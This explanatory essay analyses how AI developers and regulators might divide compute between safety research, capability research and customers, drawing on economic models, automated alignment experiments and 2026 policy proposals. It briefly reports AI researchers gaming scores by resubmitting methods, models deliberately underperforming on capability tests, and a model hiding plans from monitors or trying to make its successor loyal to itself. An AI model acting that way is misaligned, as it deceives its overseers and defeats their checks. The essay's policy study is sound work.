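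In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described how much labour would be available once AI could do all the mental work of researchers at AI companies. In his illustrative calculation, the chips used to train such a model could run it for 40 million computing steps per second. If 1,000 steps matched one second of human thought, that would equal 40,000 people working around the clock. Davidson proposed that developers commit in advance to using this labour to reduce risk.

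Plentiful AI labour could also make compute more valuable to safety research, since a shortage of people would no longer limit the number of experiments. Davidson thought the need for large experiments was the strongest objection to the idea that AI labour would make progress ten times faster. If that need also limits safety research, extra chip-hours will be most useful once there is plenty of AI labour to use them.

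But Davidson also expected extremely dangerous capabilities and new alignment problems to appear at about the same time as this labour. In Gan's scenario, a developer that waited until capability was halfway to the end point would have about three months left to produce and apply results.

Rearranging Gan's formula gives the condition for the ratio of safety compute to customer compute to rise:

g > λ/A + G/2 − r + (μ/2)·dF/dt.

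The middle part, G/2 − r, is 5.5 percent a month, and the other terms only add to it. The productivity of safety research must therefore grow by more than 5.5 percent a month before the ratio can rise, and even that may not be enough. If productivity rises steadily with capability, it has to increase more than 3.16-fold over the takeoff period. Gan tests a threefold increase and finds it can't reverse the decline at any date.

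If three-quarters of the hazard is still ahead at month 15, safety research would have to be about 5.5 times as productive then as at the start for the ratio to be as high. That falls to about 2.3 times if the returns to dedicated safety compute also grow with the square root of the total stock. So the case for waiting depends heavily on whether safety research benefits from more chips or only from a larger share of them, which nobody has measured.

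Early knowledge may also lose value as models change. In one of Gan's alternative cases, knowledge from the start of the period gives only half as much protection by the end. Among Gan's cases without spillover, the ratio can rise only in one that combines this loss with a threefold rise in productivity, and Gan doesn't establish that it would rise even then.

### Evidence from AI safety researchers

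In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic tested how well nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 could do safety research. The copies looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that the Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains did not carry over to production.

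*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes human researchers as the bottleneck in alignment because there are far more promising projects than people to work on them. Automated researchers could remove that bottleneck, at least for projects where a score can measure how well an approach works.

A larger study from August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), examined ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and giving in to prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small model for up to 48 hours. The methods they found reduced all ten failures, including on tests the copies had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

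Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced human safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. These people covered seven of the failures, and the AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a person. At those rates, five AI researchers working for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours, though the AI figure excludes the cost of the chips used for training.

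The comparison favours the AI researchers because the people could not test and revise their ideas. Each AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so part of its lead may be luck. A monitor found cheating in 2.4 percent of attempts, mostly resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

These studies show that AI can do some safety research cheaply, but they don't show how quickly its productivity is growing. The cost per AI researcher fell from $22 an hour in April to $4 in August, but the earlier figure includes training and the later one doesn't. A developer could measure growth by giving each new model the same safety problems and compute. If productivity grew at 5.5 percent a month, it would rise by about 39 percent in six months. The developer would still have to judge whether higher scores meant lower hazard.

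One experiment suggests that a developer can automate some safety work without waiting for a stronger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released model scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten failures.

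AI systems that do research also depend on earlier human work. When Chen and colleagues removed the review of existing research from a run aimed at reducing a model's tendency to agree with users' mistakes, the improvement fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent of the maximum possible. They ran each condition only once, so this is weak evidence. AI systems also need tests, because without a test for a failure they can't measure whether they are reducing it. Early research that discovers failures and builds tests for them would therefore make later research by AI systems more productive.

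The August study used very little compute for training. At half an hour each, all 1,601 methods would take about 800 chip-hours. The chips that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do that much work in less than three seconds. Small experiments can't show what a third of a developer's compute would achieve. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when a model works for days at a time, and that finding them may take many long runs. If so, safety research could improve more slowly than capability research, where feedback is easier to get.

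### Safety research that is hard to check

AI systems that do research may be least reliable at deciding whether a new model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that such systems could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. A developer can't safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. People make systematic mistakes when they judge how much such evidence proves. If the developer trains its AI researchers to win human reviewers' approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones the reviewers miss.

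Combining many studies may not solve this problem. Suppose each of five studies has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that they share a false assumption that makes them all miss it, the chance that all five miss it is at least 10 percent, more than 300 times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these shared errors than human research, because copies of one model have the same training.

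This objection is weaker for the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, because an independent test can show whether a fix works. A developer could therefore reasonably save some compute for AI researchers to fix measurable failures later. But it should spend compute early on ways to check research whose results it can't measure directly, because it will need those checks before it can trust its AI researchers with that research.

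Bowkis and colleagues consider two ways to make AI researchers more reliable at such work, neither of which is ready. A developer could train them on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to other tasks, or break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check separately. If each generation of models helps assess the next, an error in an early assessment could affect all the later ones, which is another reason to work on the problem early.

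### Why growth models point the other way

Two economic models imply that societies should devote more resources to safety as they get richer, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough. In Charles Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), researchers work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) studies a similar choice between consumption and protection from catastrophes. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk first rises and then falls, so the present could be a dangerous stage that ends when people can afford more safety.

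*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) gives two reasons for the shift toward safety as people get richer. Richer people lose less well-being when they give up a unit of consumption, and they have a more valuable future to protect. For example, if a year of life is worth the natural logarithm of consumption, a person with consumption of 10 would give up about 2.3 percent of it to avoid a 1 percent chance of dying that year. With consumption of 100, they would give up about 4.5 percent.

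Gan's result points the other way because of three assumptions:

- The service budget counts a unit of service value equally at every date, after discounting, even though customers receive far more services by the end.
- Danger ends with the takeoff period, so there is less and less hazard left to prevent.
- Safety learning depends on the share of compute, so it does not benefit from a growing stock of chips.

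If some danger continues after the takeoff period, the ratio of safety compute to customer compute falls more slowly, but it still falls if productivity is constant. The assumption about how people value services could matter more. If the value of services rises only with the logarithm of compute, growth in compute and model quality is no longer a reason to spend on safety earlier. The logarithm fits the short-run demand estimates better than the square root does.

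In that case, Gan's extended formula implies that the safety share should decline much more slowly. If capability research keeps 50 percent of compute and three-quarters of the hazard is still ahead at month 15, a safety share that started at 16 percent would still be about 12 percent. In the baseline, it falls from more than a third to 5 percent over the same period. The demand estimates that strengthen the case for slowing capability research therefore give less reason to concentrate safety compute in the early months.

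The growth models also cover much longer periods than the 18 months of Gan's scenario. A society could sensibly devote more of its income to safety over several decades while a developer uses much of its safety compute at the start of a dangerous period. A later version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), finds that some technological growth usually minimises total risk when existing technology is already dangerous. This is an argument against stopping progress altogether, but it doesn't settle how a developer should divide its compute between safety and capability.

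### Committing before the returns are known

A regulator may have to set a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. One way to choose is minimax regret, which means picking the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. A rule's regret is how much worse it does than the best rule the regulator could have chosen with full knowledge.

Suppose the productivity of safety research either stays constant or rises quickly, and a regulator has three plans to choose from. The table shows an invented probability of catastrophe for each plan, with regret in percentage points in brackets.

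| Plan | Productivity stays constant | Productivity rises quickly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend early | 50% (0) | 52% (12) | 12 |
| Spend evenly | 56% (6) | 45% (5) | 6 |
| Spend late | 64% (14) | 40% (0) | 14 |

A regulator using minimax regret would choose even spending, because its probability of catastrophe is never more than 6 percentage points above that of the best plan. This rule doesn't require estimates of how likely each case is, which is useful when nobody knows, but using it also means ignoring evidence about this. If productivity had a 90 percent chance of staying constant, spending early would give the lowest average probability of catastrophe, at 50.2 percent compared with 54.9 percent for even spending.

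The choice can also depend on plans that the regulator doesn't adopt. Suppose a fourth plan would give a probability of 66 percent if productivity stayed constant and 30 percent if it rose quickly. The largest regret is then 22 for spending early, 15 for spending evenly, 14 for spending late and 16 for the new plan, so the regulator would switch from spending evenly to spending late.

Gan applies minimax regret to 13 possible safety technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results still work on stronger models, whether it benefits from a larger stock of chips, whether danger continues after the takeoff period, and whether safety work also advances capability. The regulator must choose constant shares that stay within the service budget and the delay limit in every case.

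At the baseline budget, if customers can use all the compute freed at the end, the chosen rule gives 50 percent of compute to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety research and 35.5 percent to customers. The table shows how this rule performs under some of the technologies.

| Technology | Probability of catastrophe at full speed | With the fixed rule | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
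| A quarter of baseline productivity | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Returns grow with the stock of chips | 59.2% | 35.2% | 0 |
| Full danger continues after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capability | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |
| Returns grow with the stock, and safety work also advances capability | 59.2% | 36.2% | 5.9 |

In the ten technologies without spillover, the rule loses at most 0.15 percentage points at this budget, whether or not customers can use the freed compute. Better information would therefore hardly change the best constant shares. Uncertainty about safety is still harmful, because the probability of catastrophe under the same rule ranges from 31 to more than 99 percent. Without spillover, the regulator knows in advance how much customers will lose under each rule, and nearly the same rule within the budget is best in every case.

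The small regret also depends on what Gan holds fixed. Gan considers only constant shares, so the exercise can't measure what a regulator loses by spending too early or too late. Gan also fixes the service budget. At a quarter of baseline productivity, customers give up 11.5 percent of their services to lower the probability of catastrophe by only 1.2 percentage points. A regulator that knew this in advance might have chosen a different budget.

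Spillover matters more because it changes how much compute the regulator can put into safety research. Gan assumes that, with spillover, each unit of safety compute also advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute. Raising safety research from 5 to 14.5 percent of compute then speeds up progress as much as giving capability research another 1.9 percent of compute, and the takeoff period ends about six days earlier. If customers can use all the freed compute, the better models and earlier finish give them back roughly a third of the service budget.

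A regulator that knew about the spillover could spend that saving on more safety research. For example, it could give safety research 20 percent of compute and cut capability research to 47 percent without slowing progress. Without spillover, the same cut would delay progress, and customers would lose more services. A regulator that doesn't know which case it faces has to choose a rule that stays within its budget in both, so it leaves part of that budget unused if there is spillover.

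Most of this regret therefore comes from a missed chance to lower the risk, not from added danger. With baseline productivity, spillover raises the probability of catastrophe under the fixed rule from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, but a regulator that knew about the spillover could have lowered it to about 53.2 percent. In Gan's exercise, knowing whether there is spillover would reduce the largest regret from 5.9 percentage points to zero, while knowing only whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

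A developer could estimate some of the spillover by training similar models with and without a method from its safety team and comparing their abilities. That test would miss spillover from research tools. An automated research system that proposes training methods and keeps those that improve a safety score could probably do the same with a capability score. A developer that automates its safety research should therefore also track how much its capability teams use the same system.

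## Minimum shares and risk ceilings set by outsiders

A developer that chooses its own safety share can also reinterpret it later, as OpenAI did with its 20 percent pledge. A government could instead require every developer to give safety research a minimum share of compute. It could also cap the risk each company may run and let the company decide how to stay under the cap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, describes both options for the United States. The group wrote it in about a week and calls its ideas tentative, but it gives numbers for them, several of which Gan used in the model of funding sources.

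### 70 percent for customers and 25 for safety

The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. At most 5 percent would remain for capability research. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Some members would start the limits now.

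Either minimum alone would slow capability research if the government set it high enough. The group combines them so that companies can keep earning revenue while safety research grows. A minimum of 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause, which the group proposes as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

Serving paying and free users accounts for at most 34 percent of Anthropic's compute spending, and safety research for about 4 percent. The rule would at least double the share for users, raise the share for safety research about sixfold, and cut the compute for capability research by more than 90 percent.

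Customers may not want that much compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units and its customers will use only 50. If the 70 percent applies to the compute in use, the developer can run about 71 units, with 18 for safety and fewer than 4 for capability, and has to leave 29 idle. If it applies to all installed compute, the developer can't comply.

A developer would normally cut its prices before it left so many chips idle. But if the short-run demand estimates that Gan cites also hold for large changes, the industry would have to cut prices almost in half to double its token sales. Its revenue would hardly rise, so the extra sales would not pay for the research that developers gave up.

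### Publishing the work instead of judging its purpose

Enforcing a minimum share for safety research normally requires someone to decide which projects count, and the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find this very difficult. Its solution, which it credits to the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, is to make companies publish whatever they do with the compute set aside for safety. An auditor would then check that the results and code were published, without having to judge their purpose. Companies could also donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits.

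Publication should discourage capability research because the developer would bear the full cost and its rivals would get the results for free. For example, a new training method might use compute worth 4 and bring in 9 if the developer keeps it secret, but only 3 once two rivals use it too. The developer would gain 5 by keeping the method secret and lose 1 by publishing it.

The incentive is weaker than this suggests, because a developer that has to meet the minimum can't use that compute for anything secret. Its alternative to the training method is a published safety project, which may return nothing, so it could still prefer the training method for its return of 3. Publication would deny the developer a lead over its rivals and let everyone see what it had done, but somebody would still have to read the work and object.

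The AI Futures Project would begin with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough that a government could accept the outcome even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability. Companies would publish the results and code of every job run on this compute, except for code exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that companies disclosed any capability advance. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum towards 25 percent.

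Requiring companies to publish everything could also make the research less relevant, because they might keep their newest methods and production code out of safety experiments so that rivals couldn't copy them. For example, a team testing whether the company's monitor would catch its strongest model hiding a plan could publish everything if it used an older model and a simplified monitor, but it would learn less about the systems the company actually uses. If each experiment became half as informative, the company would learn only as much from 25 percent of its compute as from 12.5 percent spent on its real systems. Some results are also dangerous to publish, such as a list of ways to get past a monitor, which would help attackers.

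Every exception makes the research more relevant but also gives the company more room to hide capability work. The AI Futures Project therefore considers another design competitive with its own. Companies would keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability findings in its own models, and the government would adjust the minimum to account for those gains. This design requires the judgement that publication avoids, but it lets researchers study production systems. A government could combine the two designs by requiring publication by default and reserving private audits for experiments that need a production system.

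### How much the minimums would slow progress

In modelling its proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 percent of compute to capability research. Capability research would then progress as if it had 10 percent of compute. This means each unit of safety compute advances capability as much as 0.2 units of capability compute, the same rate that Gan assumes.

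Gan's formula for progress gives a rough idea of the delay. The takeoff period lasts 18 months when capability research gets half of all compute, about 28 months when it gets 10 percent (the case with spillover), and about 33 months when it gets 5 percent (the case without). The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. By this calculation, the rule would cause a delay of about 10 months with spillover, which is within that margin, or about 15 months without it, which is not, although slower US progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to copy.

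A fixed percentage also becomes less strict as the stock of compute grows. If the stock doubles every six months, 5 percent of it contains as many chips after 20 months as 50 percent did at the start.

A bigger problem is that most of the delay comes too early. With capability research at an effective 10 percent, the first half of the capability gain takes about 24 months instead of 15, while the second half takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. More than nine of the ten extra months come before the halfway point, but in Gan's scenario three-quarters of the hazard comes after it.

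The AI Futures Project raises this objection to its own proposal. It would rather gain the time late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a regulator should slow capability research mostly at the start. They disagree because in Gan's baseline a month of safety research is equally productive whatever model the researchers have, while the AI Futures Project expects stronger models to make each month more productive.

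### A ceiling on assessed risk

The AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the risk itself, once a government can run one. Several outside organisations would get the same access as an employee at each company. They would estimate the probability that the company's operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep a weighted average of their estimates below a ceiling. The group gives 1 percent a month as an example.

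That figure comes from the scenario Gan also uses, in which development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of irreversible AI takeover. The group supposes that a risk ceiling could lower this to about 40 percent without letting China overtake the United States. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, which split equally among three companies gives each 0.17. A company adding 1 percent risk a month would use up its share in 17 months.

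So the 1 percent figure fits a takeoff that lasts about as long as it would at full speed. But the group expects its rules to lengthen the takeoff, and under a monthly ceiling, a longer takeoff allows more total risk.

| Length of the takeoff period | Total risk if three companies each run at 1% a month | Monthly ceiling that keeps the total at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 1.4% |
| 17 months | 40% | 1.0% |
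| 24 months | 51% | 0.7% |
| 30 months | 59% | 0.6% |

A government that wanted to hold the total at 40 percent would do better to limit each company's cumulative hazard. A company that took longer would then have to run less risk each month.

Even a flat monthly ceiling would act much later than a fixed share of compute. If three companies split the hazard in Gan's full-speed scenario equally, each company's risk averages about 0.8 percent a month in the first half of the capability gain and about 11 percent in the second. A ceiling of 1 percent would hardly affect the first half but would force a drastic change in the second. Slowing down might not be enough, because part of the risk comes from keeping a dangerous model in use for another month. In that case, the company would also need better safeguards or would have to withdraw the model.

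The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of a risk ceiling. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, the best response is to withdraw that model until the company has a remedy, and a rule about compute shares gives the company no reason to withdraw it. A risk ceiling also rewards expensive monitoring and training methods that keep a model's reasoning readable. Companies could agree to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient, because all of them would get lower risk assessments. A company with strong evidence that its next step was safe could take it quickly.

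The group accepts that the ceiling might have to rise in the later stages. To hold the total at 40 percent with the hazard distributed as in Gan's scenario, each company would be limited to about 0.3 percent a month in the first half and more than 4 percent in the second. That would remove much of the late slowdown that makes the ceiling attractive.

A limit of 1 percent a month is very loose by the standards of other industries. The US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1 percent limit is about 14,000 times as high per hour, for a far worse outcome. The AI Futures Project still thinks companies might find the limit extremely difficult to meet, since they would need plans for surprises such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than they expected.

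### Whether anyone can assess the risk

A risk ceiling is only as reliable as the risk estimates used to apply it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but the AI Futures Project notes that it contains no probabilities. Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. They could wait for unmistakable signs, such as a billion deaths, but governments might be unable to intervene by then. Earlier signs, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, are more useful but vaguer.

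Averaging the estimates doesn't remove these difficulties. Suppose four of five assessors put a company's risk at 0.3 percent a month and the fifth puts it at 5 percent. With equal weights, the average is 1.24 percent and the company fails. If it persuades the fifth assessor to say 3 percent, the average falls to 0.84 percent and it passes. The company can therefore gain a great deal by pressuring one organisation, and nobody could tell from the estimates alone whether they reflect a real difference of opinion or successful lobbying.

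Companies can also write their risk reports to suit the rule. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for a California law and another that sets out its own policy.

Politicians could abuse a risk ceiling more easily than a minimum share. A government that disliked one company could pressure the assessors to rate it as dangerous, and the company would struggle to prove bias because the rating is a judgement. A minimum share applies to every company equally. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but compute records would make this easier to detect.

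The AI Futures Project also worries that a ceiling on near-term risk would give companies little reason to do long-run alignment research. An experiment that might make models safer in two years would not lower the risk measured in next month's assessment, so a company close to its limit would probably move the experiment's compute to monitoring. A government could correct this by keeping a modest minimum for published safety research alongside the ceiling.

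It is also unclear whether the US government could impose such rules today. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require companies to slow down with little preparation, although some of the proposals may need Congress to act. A reader of its blog replied that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, training runs or limits on capability. That would leave the Defense Production Act or emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court recently interpreted narrowly in a case about tariffs. Nobody has used either to slow a technology.

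### Moving compute only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposes a rule that would place no burden on developers at first. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm, and at what level. If developers crossed that threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and staff out of the dangerous work. Some of these resources would go to serving customers and building new applications, and some to making models safer or strengthening society's defences. IFP doesn't propose percentages for this split and leaves open whether the government should influence it at all.

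People who disagree about the future of AI could agree on such a rule. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development expects nobody to cross the threshold, so they would give up little by accepting the rule. The evidence is consistent with both views. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests show capability growing faster since its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

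The rule depends on measuring capability soon enough. In Gan's scenario, capability goes from the halfway mark to the end point in less than three months. If the threshold is at the halfway mark and the government tests models every quarter, a developer could cross it just after one test and reach the end point before the next. Companies could also deliberately make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and having AI systems review the company's research.

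Safety teams would also have to be ready, because they could receive a large amount of compute at once when a threshold is crossed. The AI Futures Project recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent before any dangerous capability appears, partly to work out what companies should publish. It also warns against relying on a future trigger, because the government may change its mind, or people may agree that AI has reached one milestone only after it has passed a more dangerous one.

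Anthropic has said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026).

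### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

A few weeks later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to postpone pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his reasons. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and no incident had forced the decision.

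In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but that the industry needs to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposes a law with five elements, covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI may improve AI, and the general pace of development. According to ABC News, the last element would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Like IFP's proposal, it depends on a threshold, but it would stop the dangerous work without directing the compute elsewhere.

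A delay doesn't automatically give safety research more compute. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. The company had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These staffing and security changes don't include a new share of compute for safety research.

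Suppose the postponed training run would have used 15 of Anthropic's 100 units of compute. If all of it went to safety research, the safety share would rise from about 4 percent to about 19 percent. But some could go to customers, who want more compute than Anthropic can supply, or to the smaller research and development projects that Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports will continue. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now spend the compute on their later training stages, as it might have done anyway. In that case, capability research would lose very little. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, most of the freed compute went to other models.

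The postponed run can also make up some of the delay. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, the same share of it contains about 17 percent more chips after six weeks. A training run that would have taken three months could then take almost two weeks less, if it can make full use of the extra chips.

The time may still help. In Gan's model, six weeks of safety research at the starting share would lower all later hazard by about 11 percent if capability did not advance during those weeks. Anthropic should gain less from delaying only pretraining. Moving more than 100 experienced people could matter more than the delay or the compute, at least where a lack of good researchers limits safety work.

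Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research aimed at improving future models. Safety work is exempt once the company has approved the model for internal use, according to Business Today, so safety teams get the model before capability teams do. If a new model would make capability research 20 percent faster, the wait would delay that research by a little over two days. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. He proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

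As an alternative to the 70 and 25 percent minimums, the AI Futures Project suggests making developers wait nine months before using a new model for capability research. A developer that trains a better model every three months would then do that research with models about three generations old. Unlike a fixed share, the wait would slow progress most at high capability levels, because it would have more effect the faster AI improved itself. It would not move any compute to safety unless the government combined it with a minimum share.

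Voluntary steps like Anthropic's are easy to reverse, and rivals don't have to follow them. Amodei seems to agree, since thezvi quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### What auditors can see

How well an auditor can check compute use depends on access, and the AI Futures Project describes several levels. An auditor could rely on what a company publishes, ask it questions, use its internal systems like an employee, work inside the company, or measure its computing directly, such as with devices attached to the network. The group thinks auditors embedded in the companies, backed by government penalties, would be enough for rules within one country. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing employees and protecting whistleblowers might even be sufficient to verify the minimum for customers.

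Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi says they have not fully delivered it because they want to protect their intellectual property. AI auditors might ease this problem, since the company could wipe their memory after each check.

Telling training from inference is also hard. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program grades them, and the company trains the model on the results. Producing the answers is inference, so a meter that recorded only whether chips were training or answering would count much of this work as inference. A cooperating outside company could also buy the answers as a customer, grade them and sell them back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. To enforce this, auditors would have to trace where a model's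 training data came from as well as check what the chips were doing.

Small amounts of relabelling matter when the rule leaves only 5 percent of compute for capability research. A developer that used 5 of its 70 customer units for capability research and recorded them as ordinary sales would double its capability compute. Dean and Larsen hope to check compute logs with an error of about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would exceed the entire capability allowance. Developers could also prepare for a limit by generating training data before it takes effect, and their engineers could keep reducing the compute needed to run models.

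An auditor could do a simpler check on published safety research by estimating how many chip-hours the experiments needed and comparing the total with the log. If the company logged 25 million chip-hours and the experiments needed only 18 million, it would have to explain the other 7 million. The auditor would need to know enough to notice an inflated estimate, but wouldn't have to decide whether any experiment was really about safety.

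Better verification tools could reduce the need for trust. IFP recommends that a consortium of government and industry develop ways to verify AI computation, with test facilities, prizes and a data centre that outsiders could fully verify. The AI Futures Project mentions secure areas of a chip that can certify which program ran, and zero-knowledge proofs, which can confirm a fact about a computation without revealing the rest of it. Such tools could confirm that a company ran the program it declared on the number of chips it declared, but not why it ran the program. A rule that depends on the purpose of research would therefore still need people who can read and judge the experiments.
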